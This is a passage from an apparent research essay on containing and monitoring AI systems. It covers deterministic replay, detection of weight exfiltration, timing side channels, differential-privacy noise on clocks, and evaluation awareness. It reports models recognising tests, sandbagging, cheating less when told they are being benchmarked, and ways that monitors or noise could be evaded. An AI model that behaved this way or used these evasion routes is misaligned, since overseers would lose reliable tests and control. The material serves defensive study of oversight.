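When a run is deterministic, overseers can replay it with far more detailed monitoring than was practical the first time, stopping at any step to inspect the system's state. As long as the system can't detect the instrumentation, everything it observes is the same as before, so it can't behave differently because of the extra scrutiny.

Developers of AI agents also use "replay" in a weaker sense, to mean reconstructing a past run from stored responses. *NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes this from running the model again. A reconstruction shows what the model did but not what was happening inside it, because the model doesn't run. Running the model again requires control over everything the agent's tools return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed alone does not guarantee that a run will repeat, especially when the model is on somebody else's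 server.

Replay can also help people test a fix. *Chronicle* (2026) runs new code against the record of an old failure to see whether the failure would still occur. This works only as long as the record contains answers to the changed agent's requests. If the agent sends a new question to a tool or another model, the record has no answer, and *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) treats such cases as outside what replay can support.

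A known seed lets monitors check the server itself. Rinberg and colleagues consider a compromised server that hides a model's weights in its ordinary answers by altering which tokens it chooses. A trusted second server that knows the seed can recompute which token the model should have chosen at each position. Small rounding differences cause some mismatches even when the server is not compromised, so a thief could hide a little data among them. For one model with 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5% of the output usable for hiding data. They estimate that stealing a terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

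*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) combines the evidence from a whole answer. In tests on four models, this method caught every altered answer when the server ignored the seed, and some when the server took the seed into account.

Rinberg and colleagues note that their check can't catch a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted server would choose the same tokens. Replay in general has this weakness, since confirming that a computation followed from its inputs does not show that the computation was harmless. Replay also does not show what the system would have done with other inputs. Ordinary replay does not reproduce how long each step took, so it can miss a message that the system sent through its timing. Wu and Ford mention that other researchers developed a specialised kind of replay that also reproduces timing, in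 order to detect such messages.

### Why encryption keys are an exception

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict, so it conflicts with the requirement for repeatable randomness. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to search. But if a program computes the key from a 32-bit seed, only about 4 billion keys are possible, and an attacker who knows the method can try them all. A longer seed prevents the search, but anyone who obtains the seed can still compute every key the program made with it.

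This may be acceptable for keys that a contained system makes for itself, since overseers usually want to be able to read its messages. It is dangerous for keys that protect other people's data, because a stolen record of seeds would expose them all. Many encryption methods also need a fresh number for each message, and some fail badly if the same number is used for two different messages. Replaying a program with altered inputs could cause this failure, because the program produces the same numbers again. Keys that protect other people's data should therefore come from an unpredictable source outside the container. The overseers' own defences need such a source too, since a random password protects a channel only if the contained system can't work out how they generated it.

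### Restricting programs instead of judging them

Overseers might prefer to leave the clock in place, inspect each program that an agent writes and run only the safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no inspection can do this perfectly. In the paper's example, a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. One program checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no set of rules that a machine can check will approve every safe program and no unsafe one.

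A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But Pérez-Acle also proved that a checker that is always right must take nearly that long in the worst case. Watching each of 2.2 million random programs for 128 steps was enough to catch every one known to be unsafe, but an agent trying to get a program past the gatekeeper would not write programs at random.

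The theorem doesn't rule out restriction by construction. A program with no instruction that opens the safe can't open it, and a checker can confirm that the instruction is absent by reading the code once. But banning the instruction also rejects harmless programs that contain it and never run it. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small model programs, the rule accepted 72% of the harmless programs with three possible states and only 47% of those with five.

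If a container has no clock, no program inside it can read the time, so nobody has to predict which programs would misuse a clock. Deterland also doesn't have to reject programs that try to read the time, because it gives them an instruction count instead and they keep running.

The proof assumes an idealised machine on which the forbidden action happens only when a program calls for it. On real hardware, a program may be able to tell time using something its designers never listed as a clock. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule also compares only what a program publishes, not when, so a program could satisfy the rule and still reveal a secret through its timing.

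## Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Hu's team and Trostle gave very different figures for the leak through fuzzy time, and neither figure guaranteed a limit on what a cleverer pair of programs could leak. In *StopWatch*, a technical report from the University of North Carolina, Li, Gao and Reiter made a more general version of this criticism. They accepted that randomising or coarsening a clock slows timing channels, but wrote that when designers choose the amount by rule of thumb, the protection "can be difficult or impossible to quantify".

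Statisticians rounded and randomised figures from sensitive datasets, such as health records, for decades before they had a formal way to calculate how much protection this gave. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced one in 2006, called differential privacy. It limits how much a published figure can depend on any one person's record, and the same mathematics can limit how much a clock reading depends on what another program is doing.

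### Why rough answers are not enough

Two answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when someone compares them. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. The difference between the answers reveals whether X has the trait. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example of a comparison over time, in which an employer sees the number of staff receiving prenatal care rise on the day a new employee starts. A program that times the machine before and after another program starts makes the same kind of comparison.

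Refusing dangerous questions doesn't solve the problem because, according to Dwork and Roth, a refusal can itself reveal something, and checking whether a series of questions is dangerous may take too much computation. Giving approximate answers helps, but with enough of them an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. Overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy no matter what method protects the data, which Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Differential privacy aims to postpone this loss of privacy for as long as possible, and it lets its users track how much protection is left.

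### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is any procedure that takes a dataset and produces an answer that is partly random. As Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, states the definition, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every set T of possible answers,

Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ

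For a clock, x and x′ can be two machine states that differ only in whether another program is busy or idle, and M(x) is the reading the contained system gets.

If δ is zero, each reading is at most e^ε times as likely in one state as in the other. At ε = 0, every reading is equally likely in both states, so the clock reveals nothing about the other program. Vadhan suggests a small ε, such as 0.1. The number δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails completely. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ still satisfies the definition.

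By Bayes' rule, a reading multiplies an observer's odds between two possibilities by the ratio of the reading's probabilities under each. When δ is zero, the definition caps that ratio at e^ε. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other program is busy, one reading at ε = 0.1 can raise the odds from even to at most 1.105 to 1, or a probability of 52.5%.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains that this reading needs an assumption about the observer. A common one is that the observer already knows everything in the dataset except one person's record. Without such an assumption, facts about the whole population are confused with facts about that person. The clock example meets the assumption if the two states of the machine are otherwise identical.

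The cap holds however the observer analyses the reading. Vadhan proves that anything an observer computes from a differentially private answer satisfies the same ε and δ, so more computing power doesn't help. Kasiviswanathan and Smith, in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), show that the guarantee also holds whatever the observer knows from other sources.

### Hiding one millisecond

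Suppose an operation takes 5 milliseconds when another program is idle and 6 when it is busy, and the overseers want ε = 0.1 for each reading. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, adds a random error z whose probability density is proportional to

e^(−|z|/b)

The number b is the scale of the noise. Shifting the error by 1 millisecond changes its density by a factor of at most e^(1/b). The overseers want this factor to be no more than e^0.1, so they need b = 10 milliseconds. In general, b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest difference they want to hide, called the sensitivity. The standard deviation is √2 times b, or about 14 milliseconds here.

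If the clock then shows 20 milliseconds, the error was 15 if the program was idle and 14 if it was busy. An error of 14 is e^0.1, or 1.105, times as likely as an error of 15. A reading of 200 milliseconds would give the same ratio, so even an extreme reading cannot reveal the secret. With bell-curve noise, more extreme readings favour one case more and more strongly, so such noise can satisfy the definition only with δ above zero.

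The drawback is that the noise has a standard deviation 14 times the difference it hides. About one reading in 20 is wrong by more than 30 milliseconds.

Some errors are negative, which is a problem when overseers want to delay an event rather than alter a number, since they can't deliver a result before it exists. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) describes how to solve this by shifting the noise upwards and cutting off whatever remains below zero. The cut makes a few outcomes possible in only one of the two cases, so the method needs a small δ. With δ at one in a million, hiding the 1-millisecond difference this way would add an average delay of about 130 milliseconds to each operation.

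### A hundred readings

If a program takes several readings with independent noise, the total ε is at most the sum of the individual values, a rule known as basic composition. The privacy budget is the largest total that overseers will accept, and each reading uses up part of it. Vadhan notes that much the same rules apply when the observer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, as an agent would.

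A hundred readings at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 10. An observer who started at even odds could in principle reach odds of e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, a probability of 99.995%.

Advanced composition gives a lower total by allowing a small δ. Some readings suggest that the other program is busy and others that it is idle, so much of the evidence cancels out. For k readings, the total is

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

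With δ at one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, for a total of about 6.3. That still allows odds of about 545 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%, and a sequence of readings has up to a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cap. The formula gives a tighter bound than the simple sum only after about 35 readings.

Both totals are upper limits on the leak, and the actual leak is much smaller. With this noise, the best possible guess after 100 readings is right about 69% of the time, whereas either limit would allow an observer to become almost certain.

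| Readings | Total ε, basic composition | Total ε, advanced composition | Best guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 52% of the time |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | Over 99.99% |

Steinke shows that the simple sum can't be improved for Laplace noise if it has to cover every possible outcome. But the worst outcome happens only if all the errors are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 readings.

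### The worst case and the average

Mutual information, the measure from the first section, averages over everything the observer might see, whereas ε applies to each reading separately. In the example, one reading gives about 0.0017 bits of information about whether the other program is busy, and 100 readings give about 0.16 bits. The average is this low because readings that suggest the program is busy mostly offset those that suggest it is idle. Vadhan proves that if ε is at most 1, the average shift in the logarithm of the odds is no more than 2ε². At ε = 0.1 this is 0.02, a fifth of the worst case.

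A low average leak can hide a rare but serious one. A faulty clock that displays a 20-bit password once in a million readings, and is otherwise blank, leaks an average of 0.00002 bits per reading, far less than the Laplace clock. But when δ is zero, no value of ε is large enough to cover the faulty clock, because it has some chance of displaying a given password if that password is the real one and no chance otherwise.

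Differential privacy can also be too strict. In the earlier cache example, a 20-millisecond clock advanced during either 2 or 4.5 reads in a million, depending on another program's recent activity. When the clock advances, the odds shift by a factor of 2.25, so ε is 0.81, eight times the value for the Laplace clock. But the average leak is tiny because the clock hardly ever advances during a read. A δ of 2.5 in a million would cover the whole difference for one read. Over four million reads, those δ values add up to more than 1 and the guarantee no longer limits the leak, which fits the earlier finding that this many reads usually reveal the answer.

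Steinke concludes that the version without δ is too sensitive to very unlikely events and that measures based on averages are not sensitive enough. Vasilikos and colleagues use a measure between the two. It compares the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt before and after the readings, using the starting beliefs that make the leak largest. It still averages over the readings, so it too could miss the faulty clock. For a short secret such as a password, overseers need the stricter measure, because a single unlucky reading could expose all of it. An average is more useful for bulk data, which takes many readings to leak.

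### Noise against side channels

StopWatch has the same aim as differential privacy but doesn't provide its numerical guarantee. It runs three copies of every virtual machine on different computers, each alongside a different set of other customers' virtual machines. All three copies observe the median of their three timings. At most one copy can share a computer with a given victim, so the median is either the timing of a copy that doesn't share the victim's computer or a value between the timings of two such copies.

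This works only if those two timings are close together. In an extreme case that Li, Gao and Reiter describe, one copy has a computer to itself, another gets almost no processor time because of a huge workload, and the third shares a computer with the victim. The third copy's timing will then usually be the median, so the victim can influence the median considerably. StopWatch has no ε for measuring how much this matters. It also uses a lot of computing power because everything runs three times, and programs that use the disk heavily slow down most.

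In *Mitigating storage side channels using statistical privacy mechanisms*, Xiao, Reiter and Zhang (2015) added differentially private noise to procfs, a set of virtual files through which Linux and Android report statistics about the system and its programs. One program can learn about another by watching these figures change. Noise can break software that relies on the figures, for instance by making a running total appear to fall, so the system adjusts the noisy figures to make them consistent again. Xiao and colleagues reported that the noise could stop known attacks while leaving the figures useful for monitoring and diagnosing faults.

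*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the overhead that such noise adds. Encryption hides what a video contains but not the size and timing of the data packets that carry it. From packet size and timing, the paper's classifier identified which of 100 videos someone was watching with over 99% accuracy. The NetShaper system collects outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals it measures the queue's length, adds noise to the result and sends that many bytes, using dummy data if the queue runs short.

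Sabzi and colleagues set out to hide differences of up to 2.5 megabytes in any five seconds of video. Keeping the total ε at 1 over four intervals required noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes per interval. Yet noise of less than 0.3 megabytes, which corresponds to an ε of about 200, defeated both classifiers they tried. The formal guarantee is meaningless at that setting, as they acknowledge, because e^200 has 87 digits.

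With ε set to 1 for every five seconds, the total ε rises to 8.9 over a five-minute video and 38.8 over an hour. At this setting, each segment of video arrived well within the five seconds it takes to play. NetShaper added about a thousandth as much extra traffic as a system that constantly sends data at its peak rate. In a separate test, small web requests took 30 milliseconds on average when NetShaper sent data every 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds when it sent every 100.

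A small amount of noise that defeats today's attacks may not defeat better ones, so the guarantee still matters. An older classifier in the same study was 85% accurate with 20 videos but only 1% accurate with 100, the same as guessing, even though the traffic was unprotected. Anyone who relied on that classifier would have concluded that 100 videos needed no defence, but the newer one identified nearly all of them.

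The same caution applies to Securitas, the system in *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026), which uses machine learning to decide how to split packets and where to insert extra ones. In experiments, it cut the accuracy of attacks by up to 96% while using about a fortieth of the bandwidth of earlier defences, and added 0.15 seconds to web page loading times. These results cover only the attacks tested and don't limit how accurate a better attack could be.

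Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise for leaks inside processors in *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*. A defender runs an attack repeatedly and calculates how much noise is needed to be, for example, 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below a chosen threshold. This gives a statistically sound measure of the protection, but the measure depends on which attack the defender runs.

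Researchers have also applied differential privacy to memory access and processor components. Oblivious RAM hides which memory locations a program uses. According to *Differentially Private Oblivious RAM* (2016), even the most efficient ordinary versions multiply memory traffic by more than 100, so the paper proposes a version that gives up a measured amount of privacy for better performance. *Synthesizing Probabilistic Saturating Counters with Differentially Private Formal Guarantees* (2026) applies differential privacy to a type of small counter that processors use to predict which way a program will branch.

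### Would it work for a contained AI system?

Differential privacy comes closer than anything else in this field to what Shovelain and Mckernon wanted from input boxing, a limit that holds however intelligent the system is. It also avoids their hardest measurement problem, finding out how much the system learned in training, because the guarantee limits how much the system's odds can change from wherever they started. The starting point still affects where the system ends up. At ε = 1, a system that was 50% sure can become 73% sure, and one that was 90% sure can become 96% sure.

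The guarantee covers only the channels to which the overseers add noise. Differentially private software has leaked data through channels that had no added noise. Ratliff and Vadhan (2024), in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, explain that a program can protect its answers and still reveal private data through how long it takes to produce them. They propose building programs whose running time changes little between neighbouring datasets, then adding a random delay to hide the remaining difference. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) continues this work and requires the answer and the running time together to satisfy the definition of differential privacy. For a container, the guarantee would have to cover, together, every clock, counter, file and message that might reflect the same secret.

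Overseers also have to decide in advance which difference to hide and how large it can be. Sabzi and colleagues assume that the applications they protect are not trying to leak their own secrets. A program that leaks on purpose could cause a larger difference than the overseers planned for. If the program can slow an operation by 10 milliseconds instead of 1, the noise from the example gives an ε of 1 per reading instead of 0.1.

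Facts that affect everything on the machine are harder to hide. Differential privacy allows a study to show that smoking causes cancer, even though this reveals something about every smoker, because the result would be the same without any one of them. Similarly, noise that hides whether one program is busy can leave the processor's typical speed easy to measure. It could be even harder to hide whether a run is a test, because that may affect many observations at once.

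The noise must also stay secret. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system for analysing data from many devices. The system's guarantees depend on nobody learning the random values it used, and the way computers round numbers can also leak information. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) lists several such "privacy hazards" that appear when people turn the mathematics into working software. In a container with repeatable randomness, the overseers can generate the noise from a seed and still replay the run, but a contained AI system that worked out the seed could subtract the noise and recover the exact time.

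Long runs are the most serious problem. A program can read a clock a million times in well under a second. To hide a 1-millisecond difference across a million readings with a total ε of 1, basic composition requires noise with a scale of about 17 minutes. Advanced composition, with δ at one in a million, reduces this to 5.4 seconds. With either amount of noise, an agent could not use the clock to check whether its code had become faster. If the overseers keep the scale at 10 milliseconds instead, the agent can average away the noise and learn any fact that stays the same.

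The budget lasts much longer for facts that change. If another program is busy for one second, only the readings affected by that second count towards the total for that event. NetShaper similarly discards data that has waited too long in its queue, so that old differences can't build up. Overseers could protect what a neighbouring program is doing at any given moment throughout a long run, provided they limit how often the agent can take readings. They could not protect a permanent encryption key this way if every use of the key affects the timing.

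Some permanent facts are easier to protect. Vadhan points out that if someone asks the same question repeatedly, the mechanism can add noise once and give the same answer every time, so repeating the question reveals nothing more. This would work for a figure such as the amount of memory in the machine, but not for a running clock, because each timing is a new measurement.

Running many copies uses up the budget faster. If 1,200 copies each receive readings about the same secret with a total ε of 1, and then share them, the combined total can reach 1,200. Overseers would have to set one budget for all the copies and stop supplying readings when it runs out. Stopping after a fixed number of readings reveals nothing, because the number doesn't depend on the secret, but stopping when a reading looks dangerous would be a refusal of the kind Dwork and Roth warn about.

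## Withholding details of the environment

Overseers can round or add noise to quantities such as times and memory sizes. They can often give a broad category instead of a specific description for facts that are not quantities, such as who the user is, which safeguards are in place and whether the run is a test.

| Fact | Full detail | Low resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | 2026 |
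| User | Ana Costa, payroll, Lisbon office | A payroll administrator |
| Hardware | The exact processor model | A server processor |
| Safeguards | Which monitors are running and what triggers them | Monitors are running |
| Test or real use | "This is a test" | None, since the answer is yes or no |

Shannon's measure applies to categories as well as numbers. Suppose a contained system is equally likely to be working for any of a company's 1,024 employees. The user's name would give it 10 bits of information. Telling it only that the user is one of the company's 32 payroll administrators would give it 5 bits and withhold the other 5. Similarly, if the system has been told only the current decade, the exact date would give it about 11.8 more bits, while the year alone would give it about 3.3.

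Several vague facts can add up to a specific one. If the company has one payroll administrator in each of 32 offices, the role and the office together identify the user. A vague fact can also reveal something exact when it changes. A system that is told only the current year learns the date if its run continues past midnight on New Year's Eve, just as it learns the exact time when a coarse clock ticks.

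### Deciding what is sensitive

Security engineers usually know which information they have to protect. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out that this is much less clear with a capable AI system, because anything it learns about the obstacles in its way could help it get past them. Their examples include personal details about the researchers, manuals for the container's hardware and software, and books on cybersecurity, negotiation or psychology. A more sophisticated system could learn psychology from novels, and one that can run experiments might discover facts about its surroundings that aren't in any document.

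Their advice depends on how much inconvenience developers will accept. At the lightest level, researchers avoid giving the system sensitive material, perhaps with the help of a content filter, since a large dataset can easily include some by accident. At the middle level, the system interacts only with a virtual environment that contains as few clues as possible about the outside world. They suggest that DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games arguably worked this way already. At this level, researchers also prevent the system from accumulating information about them between runs.

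The strictest level would run all of the system's computations inside a virtual world, with a guarantee that even a full description of that world would reveal nothing significant about the real one. Dalrymple's deterministic sandbox has a similar aim. Babcock and colleagues thought such a guarantee might not be achievable.

Hiding details of a container resembles "security through obscurity", a dismissive name for defences that work only while attackers don't know how they work. They tend to fail because attackers can buy the product, take it apart and share what they find. Babcock and colleagues see containment as different in an important way, because researchers control everything a contained system learns from, whereas a product's maker can't control what its attackers learn from.

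That assumption was reasonable for a game-playing program in 2017, but it doesn't hold for a language model trained on the web, where researchers publish their tests and safeguards. Cam (2026), who works with the research group Geodesic, suggests in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that AI companies regain some of the lost control by filtering details of specific tests, training environments and oversight mechanisms out of the data they use to train potentially dangerous models. Cam thinks this is technically feasible but admits that the case for it relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, which Geodesic has begun to test.

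Even with such a filter, a safeguard that works only while hidden will fail once the system infers it. Withholding details makes more sense as an extra layer over safeguards that would probably hold anyway. Babcock and colleagues recommend such overlapping layers. They also want to keep the system from reading the details of its tripwires, which are monitors that shut it down when they detect something suspicious.

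Withholding information about people conflicts with another goal of AI safety, value learning, in which a system learns what humans value and acts on it. The system needs to know about human preferences, but the same knowledge would help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some of this information might be enough for value learning but not for manipulation. They still expected value learning to make withholding information less effective, so developers would need other protections.

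Language models learn from human text, which has largely settled this conflict in favour of value learning. Overseers can still withhold facts about the people who run the system. Those facts would help the system manipulate them but would teach it very little about human values.

### How often models recognise a test

For monitoring, the most important fact to withhold may be whether a run is a test. Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use, and the prediction is less reliable if the model can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

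A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the results in more than one direction. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, explains that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. On a test of behaviour, it might act more honest and cooperative than it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) add in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

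The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it may be in a test. According to Fortune (2025), this happened in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues cite another figure from Anthropic's report on the same model, a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training, so the result depends heavily on what researchers count and when. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

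Researchers can also ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions of this kind about every transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 89%, for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three large US companies, the newest model tested did best.

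Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice without a prompt, assuming the models answered honestly. The real sessions came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. How real a real session looked also depended on which model had written it. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking of the models.

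A third method examines the model's internal states, since the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones, with scores above 70% on the same scale.

Anthropic's version of this method also considers whether recognizing a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's latest report. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,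 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Evaluation awareness has also risen in Chinese models, from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says its risk assessment is limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

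### More realistic tests

Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5's awareness did not undermine its assessment of the model as safe, but called it an "urgent sign" that the test scenarios needed to be more realistic. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the company withheld the full results of a set of three test scenarios that gave the model opportunities for extreme acts such as blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had clearly recognised all three, so the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

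OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. The test therefore contains little that a designer had to invent.

When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. The simulated conversations also matched real ones in how often models mentioned a test or engaged in "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario.

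By these percentages, GPT-5.2 was about 18 times as likely to apply the "test" label to a traditional test as to a real conversation. The label's absence revealed even more, since GPT-5.2 left it off 94.6% of real conversations but almost no traditional tests. Both ratios are close to 1 when simulated conversations are compared with real ones. Differential privacy uses ε to cap ratios of this kind, but these figures describe one model's guesses and don't limit what a better reader could infer.

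The simulations also predicted real behaviour fairly well. OpenAI forecast how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur after several releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10. Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on public conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

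Agents are harder to test this way because a simulation has to reproduce what their tools return, such as the contents of files. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools, and a model then compared the simulated sessions with real ones. At first, the simulated sessions passed for real only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, including the original session and the code as it stood at the time.

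Replaying ordinary conversations reveals little about dangers that rarely come up in them. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still relies on specially constructed tests for rare, severe cases. Realism is therefore harder to achieve for the extreme acts that Anthropic's three scenarios were meant to study than for common misbehaviour.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

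A model that recognises a test would cause little trouble if it behaved the same anyway. Evidence on whether models do behave the same is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning being in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Anthropic likewise reported only modest effects for Sonnet 5.

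Other results show larger effects. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved moderately more often when researchers suppressed part of its internal representation of being in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found no egregious misbehaviour in the same model, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that models can look safer partly because they recognise a test.

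In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they often cheated. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls the results very tentative, but they fit Anthropic's figures, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products share one underlying model.

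Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them what the test was measuring had a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

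A model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested. This might also explain peralice's result, because the added line described the benchmark as measuring behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, similarly warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

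Li and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores alongside test results. cheema also wants companies to report how awareness affects behaviour, and complains that Anthropic's report gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The complaint is fair because a reader who knows only that awareness influenced 43% of transcripts can't tell whether the tests made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

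### Quirks and suspicion

Chalmers expected a clever enough system to find quirks in any world people designed for it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model recognised the test it was taking. Newer models have also improved on older ones, so a test that seems realistic today may not seem so to next year's models.

Overseers need tests and real use to look alike, and in principle they could change either one to achieve this. A test can still have quirks, because real conversations can look artificial too. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

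In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose making real use resemble safety tests. They are concerned about a model with hidden bad intentions that behaves well unless it is sure it is in real use. If such a model could never be sure, it might keep behaving well.

Good behaviour that comes from suspicion still prevents harm, but it doesn't show overseers what the model would do without the suspicion, and it may end when the suspicion does. The proposal could also backfire with models that have no hidden intentions. All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in real use, so making real use look more like a test might make them less safe. A model that mistakes a real emergency for an exercise might also take less care to avoid harm.

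Developers can instead try to train models to behave the same whether or not they are being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its published principles for Claude, as cheema notes. It allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test, but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. If this training worked perfectly, developers wouldn't need to hide tests from the model. But they can check whether it worked only by comparing the model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, so they would still need some tests that it can't recognise.

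### Withholding and deceiving

A clock that shows only the year withholds the month, while a clock set to the wrong year gives false information. Similarly, a prompt can omit whether a run is a test or falsely state that the run is real. Simulated tools fall between the two because they rely on giving the model a false impression, though they may do so without any false statement. Developers can make this less deceptive by telling models in general that some runs are tests and that they won't be told which, as an employer might announce fire drills without giving the dates.

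The main argument against deceiving models is that developers may later need a model to believe them, for example when they tell it that an emergency is real or that an instruction to stop comes from them. If developers say "this is real" as often in tests as in real use, a model that knows this has no reason to believe the statement when it is true. Later models could also learn to distrust developers, because people publish accounts of tests and companies train new models on text from the web. Withholding a fact does less damage to trust, because a model that works it out does not also learn that its developers lie.

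Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it suspected it was being tested and added, according to Fortune, "I’d prefer if we were just honest about what’s happening". This is weak evidence of what the model wants, since its training shaped how it talks about honesty, but it shows that a model can notice a pretence and object to it.

On the other side, developers can't study some of the most serious misbehaviour without invented scenarios. They shouldn't give a model a real opportunity to frame someone for a crime, for example, but an invented one harms no one. Without such tests, developers would have much less evidence about how a model behaves under extreme conditions when they release it. A model might also learn to accept invented scenarios as part of testing, as people accept drills, and still trust what its developers tell it at other times.

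Little direct evidence exists on whether deceiving models in tests makes them trust their developers less. The case for explicit lies is still much weaker than the case for invented scenarios. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were being tested hardly changed their behaviour, so falsely telling them they are not being tested may gain little, while making the same assurance less believable when it is true.

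## What the restrictions cost and when they are worth it

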